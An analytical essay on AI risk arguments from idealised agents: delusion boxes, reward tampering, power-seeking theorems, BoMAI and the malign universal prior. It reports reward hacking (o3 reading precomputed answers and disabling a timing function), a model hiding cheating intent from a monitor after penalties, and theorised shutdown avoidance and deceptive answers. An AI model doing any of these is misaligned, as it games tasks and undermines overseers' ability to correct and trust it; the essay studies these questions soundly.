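The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns only randomness. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so a learner would gain nothing from it. The theory is much weaker for structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a similar assumption, that some data have an epiplexity of at least order log n, which they call a very modest amount. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

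Epiplexity explains how AlphaZero's network can contain a lot when its training code contains little. An observer with enough time can replace the network with the training code and rerun the 9 hours of training on more than 5,000 chips. An observer with only a minute to choose a move can't do this and needs the trained weights. With vastly more time than retraining takes, the best description is the exhaustive search, and hardly any structure remains to be learned. Finzi and colleagues offer this as an explanation but do not report a measured epiplexity for AlphaZero.

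### Three paradoxes and the experiments

Finzi and colleagues set out three claims that follow from standard information theory but seem to conflict with practice. The first is that deterministic processing cannot create information. They tested this claim with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every update, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any one of them. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates.

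| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly reached the best predictions |
| 30 | maximal | almost none | none |
| 54 | medium | high | slow and continuing |

Almost identical programs, run for the same number of updates, produced a simple pattern, apparent noise and a mixture of the two from which neural networks kept learning. To estimate epiplexity, the researchers measured how much information a network absorbs during training. A rough estimate adds up, over the whole run, how far the prediction error is above its final level. A stricter estimate is usually several times smaller, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both depend on what neural networks can learn, and some other program might do better.

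The second claim is that the order of the data makes no difference. For an observer with unlimited computing power, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on records of chess games. In one version, the moves came before the final position, so the network could follow them to work out the position. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained in the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

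Finzi and colleagues dispute the third claim, that a model trained to predict data can learn no more than what is contained in the process that generated the data. They quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader predicting the name must work it out from the clues. In the corresponding experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four updates on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network had to learn to infer the missing cells, a skill that the generating program never used. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially.

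More computation can also make it unnecessary to learn structure. When networks had to predict rule 54 after 64 updates in one go, they learned more of its recurring patterns as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out a row after every fourth update did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. An observer with unlimited computation would do that from the start, so there is little to learn under a theory without computing limits.

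Among the natural datasets compared at a fixed budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. A system that generated its own training data could increase its epiplexity indefinitely by learning the behavior of automata that serve no purpose. The measure removes an objection to self-improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular system will improve.

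### Observation and cost

Some facts can't be deduced by any amount of thinking. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI system can't find out how it landed by building a more intelligent successor. The commenter who proposed the AlphaZero test gave this example and considers it the true core of @atroyn's argument. The same is true of whether a new drug works in patients, unless existing data settle the question. In such cases, the data-processing inequality holds with or without a limit on computation.

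The same commenter doubts that people who expect self-improvement have overlooked this, since AI systems can still do so much with what is already available. They haven't drawn every conclusion from what they know or examined all the data they could download. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof started from axioms that mathematicians already had, so it took computation and no new observation. A system could also rewrite its code to run faster, or start a million copies of itself. A million identical copies are at most a few dozen bits more complex than one, but they can do far more work in a day.

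Those copies need hardware, which limits real self-improvement in a way the log n bound leaves out. The bound counts AlphaZero's 700,000 training steps as 20 bits, but the self-play for chess used 5,000 chips for about 9 hours, or about 45,000 chip-hours. In the experiment with hidden cells, each additional cell multiplied the computation needed for training, though it would have added no difficulty for an observer with unlimited computing power.

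AI research differs from the closed loop Zenil analyses because new code runs or crashes, and a training run produces a model that researchers can test. AI systems already do part of this work. Scientific American quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'". He described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". In METR's results from November 2026, the fast progress on software tasks did not extend to designing useful AI evaluations. Neither Clark's description nor METR's results measure how much these systems speed up AI research.

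## Risk arguments from ideal agents

AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, however much computation that takes. Several well-known arguments for AI risk start from agents like this. Their conclusion is that such an agent would take control of its own reward, avoid being switched off and gather resources, and that a sufficiently capable real system would do the same. One step of such an argument may hold only if the agent has unlimited computation, while another may hold even if it has very little, so each step has to be checked separately.

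### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI that differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations with anything it chooses.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
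| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument compares two expected rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that it has a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box always gives a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

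P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent switches by the time P reaches about 67%. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent switches by the time P reaches about 91%.

This argument hardly depends on unlimited computation. The agent only has to know about the box and compare two numbers, and Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to know about the box. Much simpler learners find such shortcuts by trial and error. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated gardener that lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see. The gardener learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

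In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds by defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. A gardener built this way gains nothing from the bucket, because its model still contains dry tomatoes. This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard accepts that, but points out that an inaccurate model also causes simpler disasters, such as drying one's hair with a pistol. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, likewise treats tampering as a question of incentives and describes designs that remove the agent's reason to tamper.

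Ring and Orseau's second result relies much more on idealisation. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their example, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the reward to 0. An agent with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it maximises reward by surviving as long as possible. The proof covers an agent that already knows its environment and can watch for threats while faking its reward. An infinitely fast outside computer runs the agent's code, so computing time never limits the agent. A real system could have the same incentive but fail to notice a threat or find a way to avert it.

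### A magic box and a camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter summarise it in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

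Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test these two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will discard the first hypothesis. It then has a reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that no energy would be left for humans to live on.

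In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind this conclusion.

| Assumption | Does it need unlimited computation? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human | No |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests hypotheses when the information is worth the cost | No, good approximate planning is enough |
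| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis | No, this depends on its design and its task |
| 4. Experiments cost it little | No, but it must care about the fairly distant future |
| 5. Its possible actions include some way to take lasting control of its reward | No, though finding the way may take a great deal |
| 6. It usually beats a weaker opponent in any contest it can win | No, but it needs a large advantage over people |

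None of the six assumptions requires an agent like AIXI, so the argument doesn't fail just because real computers are finite. The argument does need an agent far more capable than its opponents. The assumptions can fail for other reasons. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program, since the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up too much of the time that matters to it.

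Cohen doubts that the argument applies to an agent that is only somewhat advanced. If such an agent tampered with its reward but couldn't take over the world, people would switch it off, so tampering would be a poor way to earn long-term reward. On this reasoning, agents should behave well until they are strong enough to take over. But that prediction assumes that a weaker agent foresees being caught, and a bounded agent may not. If one were caught tampering early, people would get a warning that the ideal theory doesn't predict.

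The agent demands all available energy because it maximises very exactly. Cohen says an agent would act to raise its chance of lasting success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. An agent whose estimates are off by 1% couldn't detect this gain, which is less than one in a million. It might still follow a rough rule that more protection is better, which needs no precise estimate. Limits on computation therefore make the last step less certain without ruling it out.

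Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objects to an earlier step. He argues that reward shapes an agent during training, but the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. A dog bred for obedience doesn't have to know that breeders selected its ancestors. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what counts as success. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that learn new tasks as they go, but it is weaker for a system whose training has already fixed what it does.

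### Power-seeking in a small decision tree

An agent might also resist being switched off because this would prevent it from reaching its goals, whatever they are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for optimal policies, which always choose the actions that lead to the most reward.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hallway. The hallway leads to rooms A, B and C, and the agent stays for ever in whichever room it enters. It maximises its average reward over time, so only its final state matters. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three-quarters of them.

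Turner and colleagues call the full set of such rearrangements an orbit. Their theorem says, roughly, that if one choice leads to a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of the futures available after another choice, the first choice is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as the second. The hallway's futures include three copies of shutdown's. They also define the power of a state s as

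Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and V* is the total reward from the best policy. The E means an average over the possible reward functions. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of ½, the average of one such reward. The hallway has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three.

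The 2019 theorem guaranteed only that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown in an example like this. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise the guarantee to three-quarters for a very similar example with four final states. They suggest that dying immediately in Pac-Man is optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

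They also extend the result to agents that are not optimal. The agent only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters, such as which outcome has which reward, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose an agent in the tree picks the best final state 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It avoids shutdown 90% of the time for the 18 orders in which a room is best, and 30% of the time for the other 6. So, despite its mistakes, it is still more likely than not to avoid shutdown for three-quarters of the orders.

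The theorem therefore doesn't require unlimited computation, though it does require some foresight. If the hallway has its own reward, an agent that looks only one step ahead compares that reward with the reward for shutdown. It then enters the hallway in half of all rearrangements of the rewards, however many rooms lie beyond. An agent programmed to shut down at midnight regardless of the rewards isn't retargetable.

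### From most rewards to actual agents

In these theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the possible rearrangements, not most of the reward functions that developers would choose or most of the goals that training would produce. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, centres his criticism on this difference.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help agents with many goals to achieve them. The second is that many agents would pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

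Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections:

- The theorems prove something other than the third claim, for example that agents tend to keep their options open.
- They treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model their thinking with simple reinforcement learning.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- Some of the dangers they identify may have easy technical fixes.
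- They consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

The second objection is the weakest against the 2022 theorem, which applies to any retargetable agent, however it makes decisions. The third is harder to answer, because a developer who wants an AI system to shut down on request will choose rewards for that purpose rather than shuffle them at random.

The 2026 paper drops some of these objections and develops others. One of its examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If Dreamland added six final states to the tree in place of shutdown, it would contain the best final state for two-thirds of the rearrangements. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem can either accept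 that Dreamland would solve the problem or say that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same and value them alike. If they choose the second option, we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

This is a strong objection, because the share of an orbit depends on how someone divides the world into states. The theorem doesn't determine whether counting one sheep and counting two are separate outcomes. A defender needs evidence that training treats the chosen states as interchangeable.

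Thorstad also argues that we can't predict how an actual agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more bad rearrangements without making him more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, an AI system trained on a lot of human writing may be very unlikely to acquire most of the values in an orbit.

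His case for optimism is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but only weak evidence about what a trained agent would do to achieve a high score.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but, as Thorstad points out, they don't prove it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares did derive that an agent would take resources, in an earlier model from 2015. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain any region it is indifferent to. The result depends heavily on that indifference. An agent with unlimited computation that cared about the people in every region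 would act differently.

### An agent outside its world

Most arguments about shutdown assume that an agent knows it can be shut down. AIXI can't fully represent that possibility. Each of its hypotheses is an environment that some program can compute, but no program can compute AIXI, so no hypothesis contains an exact copy of it. Its formula also assumes that actions come from outside the environment and that the same rule will choose all future actions.

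AIXI could learn that a hammer blow stops other computers, and it could consider a hypothesis in which hitting a certain computer means that it gets no more reward. But it can't represent the hammer changing the rule by which it chooses its actions, and it can't learn from its own destruction, since it makes no observations afterwards. It might learn some caution if minor damage lowered its reward. Its memory, like its decision rule, is outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, note that an agent with unlimited resources is normally assumed to remember everything perfectly, whereas the world can alter a real agent's memory. They show that only truly random behaviour is optimal in some environments that can alter the agent's memory.

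In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter defined AIXI's chance of death as any amount by which its probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1. The shortfall arises because some programs never produce another percept. After death, the reward is always 0. If AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 per step while alive, it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, it expects −0.7 per step and prefers to die, even though the change doesn't affect how it ranks courses of action that it is sure to survive.

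The theory of AIXI therefore gives little support to the prediction that a powerful agent will protect its hardware. Ring and Orseau obtained that behaviour only by putting the agent's code inside the environment. It gives equally little support to the reassuring idea that such an agent won't see itself as part of the world and so won't resist shutdown. Language models learn from text that describes servers, developers and shutdowns. They can use that information in a plan without an exact model of themselves, just as people can avoid a cliff without knowing how their brains work.

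Several researchers have tried to model the ideal agent as part of its environment, as Orseau and Ring did with their space-time embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on embeddedness failures focuses on a variant of AIXI that uses one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. The agent can therefore have beliefs about its own behaviour, although its decision rule is still uncomputable. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues took a similar approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents are uncertain about their own future actions, and each can treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. This allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve. These agents are still idealised, so the work addresses AIXI's separation from its environment more than its unlimited computation.

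Wyeth thinks the separation matters less in practice than critics suggest. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he argues that pretrained language models are close to black-box predictors, that developers then train them on rewards, and that self-improvement has so far looked more like faster software engineering than an agent rewriting itself. He also accepts that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without exposing an explicit plan, so the picture of AIXI as a predictor plus a planner may overstate how much developers can inspect or control.

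### Goals and intelligence

Another argument is that high intelligence would not by itself make an AI system's goals good. The general claim, which Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. Ideal agents make this claim look obvious. For example, Ring and Orseau turned one agent into four by changing its utility function and how it weights the future, while keeping its beliefs and planning method the same.

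Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She grants that an ideal agent with unlimited computation divides neatly into beliefs and values, but one with limited computation has to decide what to think about, and its values affect that decision. Learning can also change the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. Someone who wanted to maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning wood, would need a new goal after learning modern chemistry. Taylor concludes that real minds have many parts that are neither pure belief nor pure value. She also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up with the same values.

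Her objection works against the strongest version of the thesis, because some goals take too much computation for a bounded agent to pursue well. A bounded agent that wanted to play only perfect chess moves usually couldn't tell whether it had succeeded, though an agent with unlimited computation could. A goal may also affect how quickly an agent learns, since an agent that cares only about paperclips has less reason to study poetry.

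The risk argument requires only that some harmful goals be compatible with great ability, not that any goal is. Many harmful goals are no harder to pursue than harmless ones. Making money for a thief, for example, takes much the same skills as making money for a charity. However, Taylor's objection means that nobody can derive a trained system's likely goals by taking an ideal agent and choosing its utility function at random.

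### Staying close to a human imitator

A theorem about ideal agents is more useful if researchers can look for its effects in a real system. Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell tried this with a common safeguard for language models in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty if its behavior moves too far from the imitator's.

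The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short:

KL(π, β) = E[log₂ π(x)/β(x)],

where β(x) is the probability that the imitator would produce the behaviour x, π(x) is the same for the agent, and the average is over the agent's behaviour. If the agent always does x, the penalty is simply log₂ 1/β(x). Behaviour to which the imitator gives one chance in 1,024 costs 10 bits.

If a careful human would never do x, a penalty based on the human's true probabilities would be infinite for doing x. But an imitator can't be certain what the human would do in a situation that never came up in its training. If it weighs hypotheses as Solomonoff induction does, it gives some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour. Following a pattern that takes 50 bits to describe adds roughly 50 bits to the agent's total penalty, or only 0.005 bits per word if the pattern continues for 10,000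 words. The theorem shows that, once something unprecedented has happened, an agent can get close to the highest possible reward for a small total penalty. An agent that benefits from this also has a reason to bring about unprecedented situations.

The full result depends on an imitator with unlimited computation. "Try every plan and follow the best one" is a short description, so a universal prior gives it substantial weight. But with 100 successive yes-or-no choices, carrying it out can mean examining 2¹⁰⁰ plans, which no real imitator could simulate. Under a prior that penalizes running time as Levin's Kt does, the search would have about 100 bits more complexity. Simple patterns that are fast to compute, such as repeating a phrase, would still have low complexity. A real imitator may therefore allow simple behaviour that no human would choose, which is a weaker version of the problem.

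Cohen and colleagues looked for this failure by training Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. The original model wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator that the teacher was meant to stay close to. The teacher's reward was a separate program's score of how positive each student reply sounded. They report evidence that their theorem is plausibly relevant in practice, but acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. A reward that measures only how cheerful a student sounds is easy to exploit whether or not the theorem's explanation is right, so the experiment gives that explanation at best modest support. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one that asks for help when it is unsure what the human would do.

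### A guarantee in the limit

Proofs of safety can also depend on ideal agents. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which Cohen posted for comment in 2019, presents an algorithm called BoMAI and argues that, in the limit, it is at least as intelligent as a human and doesn't seek power in the outside world. The published version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describes BoMAI as an answer to AIXI's tendency to take over its own reward.

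BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It maximizes only its reward in the current episode. If the operator leaves the room, the episode effectively ends and BoMAI receives no more reward. It has no incentive to influence the outside world, because any benefit would come after the episode had ended.

This reasoning fails if BoMAI has the wrong hypothesis about its reward. For example, it might believe that its reward is a number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could change after the episode. This hypothesis and the correct one both fit all the data as long as nobody tampers with the memory. The published version penalizes hypotheses that need more memory to compute, on the assumption that these include the ones involving the outside world, so BoMAI rejects them. Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually rejects the dangerous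 hypotheses, but the proof gives no usable date for when this happens.

Cohen suspects that BoMAI would be safe throughout its life, but he accepts that he hasn't proved it. A human could control its exploration for the first episodes, which would postpone the risk, but BoMAI might still be unsafe for a period after that. He argues that it would have to be badly confused to be dangerous then, like a self-driving car that misreads the road.

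Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned what the limit shows about practice. BoMAI chooses its actions by considering every possible sequence in the episode. With two options at each of 100 steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, which would take about 40,000 years to check at a billion billion per second. Christiano pointed out that a group of 2¹⁰⁰ humans could do the same search, and would probably do something smarter. He argued that if an algorithm becomes safe only when it also needs an infeasible amount of computation, its limit is a poor guide to its behaviour at any finite time. Cohen expected practical versions to replace the exhaustive search with one that needs less computation, and agreed that somebody would have to check whether this broke the guarantee.

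Even the eventual guarantee covers less than most people mean by safety. Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, the operator will leave the room and BoMAI will lose its remaining reward, so it does better to answer no. The operator may then die, even though BoMAI has no goal outside the room.

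A guarantee that takes effect only after an unknown number of episodes also doesn't rule out a disaster before then. Christiano noted that asymptotic safety is easier to prove if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time. Proofs of danger have the same limitation. Wyeth writes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, "at best", and a proof that an ideal agent eventually takes over its reward doesn't establish when this would happen.

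### Reward hacking in trained models

AI models have already shown, in a mild form, some of the behaviour that these arguments predict. In June 2025, METR reported that recent models were reward hacking, meaning that they got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the model could read the scoring code in many of the research tasks.

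In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. It searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a function that the test needed to measure the program's speed. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of strategy was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Thorstad's test of GPT-4o relied on the model's stated moral judgement, but o3 cheated even though it could correctly judge what the user wanted.

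The cheating did not require anything close to unlimited computation or a plan to escape human control. It lasted for one task, and evaluators could find it by reading the record. It supports the first step of Ring and Orseau's argument, that an agent trained to maximise a signal may interfere with the signal, but gives little support to the later steps, in which the agent defends its reward forever against everyone else.

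Attempts to train the behaviour away can make it harder to detect. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a model that learned to make software tests pass without writing working code. It often stated its intention in the reasoning it wrote before answering, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for such statements, it learned to leave them out and often kept cheating.

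## Whether the universal prior would be hostile

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could be dangerous even to someone who only wanted predictions from it. The prior gives weight to every program that fits the data, and more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes would contain intelligent agents. These agents might predict our data correctly for a long time in order to mislead us when it mattered. Christiano called the prior "malign" for this reason. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten later posts that develop or dispute his argument.

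### Agents inside programs

Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), using the example of predicting what a person will type next. Several kinds of program could do this:

- One simulates the person and the surrounding room.
- One simulates the whole Earth and reads off what the person types.
- One simulates our universe from its beginning and then finds the person in it.
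- One simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

The program that simulates the least may not be the shortest. Describing a furnished room takes many bits, but a universe can begin in a very simple state, so a program that starts at the beginning of the universe may be shorter, even though it also has to specify where to find the person. If another universe has simpler laws than ours and its inhabitants do the work of finding the person, the program that simulates that universe could be the shortest of all.

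The rest of the argument is about what those inhabitants would do.

1. Intelligent life evolves in some universes with very simple laws, and over time it gains control of much of its universe.
2. The inhabitants discover the laws and realise that a short program could be generating their universe. The output of that program would then carry weight in the universal prior.
3. They work out how such a program might turn events into output, for instance by reading the state of one location every million steps, and they take control of the likeliest locations.
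4. They simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
5. They make their own output match the observations of those people. When an important decision comes up, they send a false prediction that leads to the choice they want.

Xu's example of such a decision is which program to write and run next. A false prediction could lead us to run a program that served the agents' aims.

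Xu argues that a program can predict well and then turn hostile without extra code for the change, because the change comes from a decision by the simulated agents. The code contains only the laws of the simulated universe and a rule for reading output. Xu is replying to the objection that the change would require extra code and so make the program longer than an honest one.

The known guarantees for the universal prior don't exclude this either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the standard result that the prior's predictions become accurate with enough data from a computable source. For data without randomness, the predictor's total loss, measured in bits, is at most the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If that program has 1,000 bits, the predictor could give the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000 about a hundred times, since each such error adds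 about 10 bits to the loss. Hostile agents may need only one such error. Christiano accepts that they could do only limited harm if no single decision mattered much, because each false prediction would reduce their weight.

### How many bits a hostile universe needs

Xu bases his estimate on Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. Known programs for it take 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the rule that reads the output. That makes about 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. By contrast, he expects anyone using the prior for an important decision to have given it at least a megabyte (about a million bytes) of observations.

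Xu infers that any program that fits the observations must be at least a million bytes long, but a short program can produce a lot of data, such as the digits of π. The hostile program and the honest one must also fit the same observations, so their relative weight depends only on the difference in their lengths. A hostile program 10 bits shorter than the honest one has about 1,000 times its weight, or 99.9% of their combined weight, while one 10 bits longer has 0.1%. The 8-byte starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has found a pattern that produces intelligent life.

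The case for a shorter hostile program is that an honest one has to pick out a particular camera or keyboard from everything in the universe. The hostile program doesn't have to, because its inhabitants choose their own targets and can ignore unimportant ones. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the possible versions of the prior, and about one decision in a thousand. Together these guesses give the hostile program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits in length. The invariance theorem can't help check them because it disregards constant differences in length, and the dispute is entirely about such differences.

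The argument uses unlimited running time in several places. A program loses no weight for simulating billions of years of evolution, or for simulating inhabitants who then spend billions of years studying other universes. It also loses little weight for waiting a very long time before reading any output, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

The agents themselves would still have to use computation that could go to other things they value, and they might decide that the influence wasn't worth it. Christiano replies that they could run the simulations once and reuse the results. They could also make the attempt only some of the time. If they outweighed the honest program by 1,000 to 1 and acted in half the cases, they would still outweigh it by 500 to 1.

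### Sending a message out of a simulation

Michael Cohen, whose proposed agent BoMAI also relies on a prior over programs, doubts that the inhabitants could control the output. The rules that run a simulated world are separate from the rules that write the program's output, and nothing inside the world reveals what the program writes. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", so the inhabitants would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, an equally short one writes a 0. Cohen concludes that the inhabitants would have no way to favour one prediction over another.

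Christiano's answer on this last point is convincing. Suppose the observations so far are 0110 and the agents want the prior to predict a 1 next. They try to send 01101. A machine that swaps 0s and 1s outputs 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so the observations have already ruled it out. The agents' message therefore counts only on machines that transmit it as intended. They could also send it in many ways at once, such as in the pattern of very high-energy collisions or the arrangement of huge structures. Most attempts would fail, but an output rule that reads one particular camera on Earth is also very unlikely.

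Cohen accepted that the agents would not be completely ignorant and estimated how many bits each part of the argument requires. He compared the result with the length of a program that searches possible worlds for data on which important decisions are based and outputs those data honestly. Such a program would have the same advantage as the agents without containing any.

| Requirement | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
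|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has written no output before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how it produces output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to falsify them later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the hostile program | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the honest search is 66 bits shorter, so it outweighs the hostile program by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁹. Cohen later reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a 51-bit gap. Christiano expects the opposite, because he thinks a signal designed by an advanced civilisation to be easy to find would take fewer bits to specify than "data that someone uses for an important decision". Neither has derived his numbers from an actual universal machine, and the range for one row of the table is more than twice as wide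 as the gap.

### Predicting a prior that contains the predictor

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a difficulty that counting bits can't resolve. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can only simulate people who use a computable approximation. But their own program has its guaranteed weight in the exact prior. To gain anything, they would need to know that influencing the exact prior also influences the approximation people use.

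Simulating such people also leads to a loop, because their approximation must run many programs, including the one that contains the agents. The agents then simulate a world containing a predictor that runs a copy of the agents' own world. Each level must also compute much that is irrelevant to the prediction, such as distant galaxies, so the copy runs more slowly than the original.

Suppose the copy runs at a thousandth of the speed and the agents start it when their universe is 10 billion years old. A billion years later, the copy is one million years old. It needs 10 trillion years to reach the moment when they started it. When they see the predictor read a signal from their world, the time to send that signal has long passed. They could still guess that the predictor will read from the same place again, but they would need a very long-range forecast to work out which future message they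 want to send.

Nostalgebraist adds that people choose prediction methods that work in practice, so they would favour fast programs. A program that simulates a universe and waits for life to evolve is extremely slow. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior, but they can't predict it well enough to benefit. They have little influence over the practical methods that they can predict.

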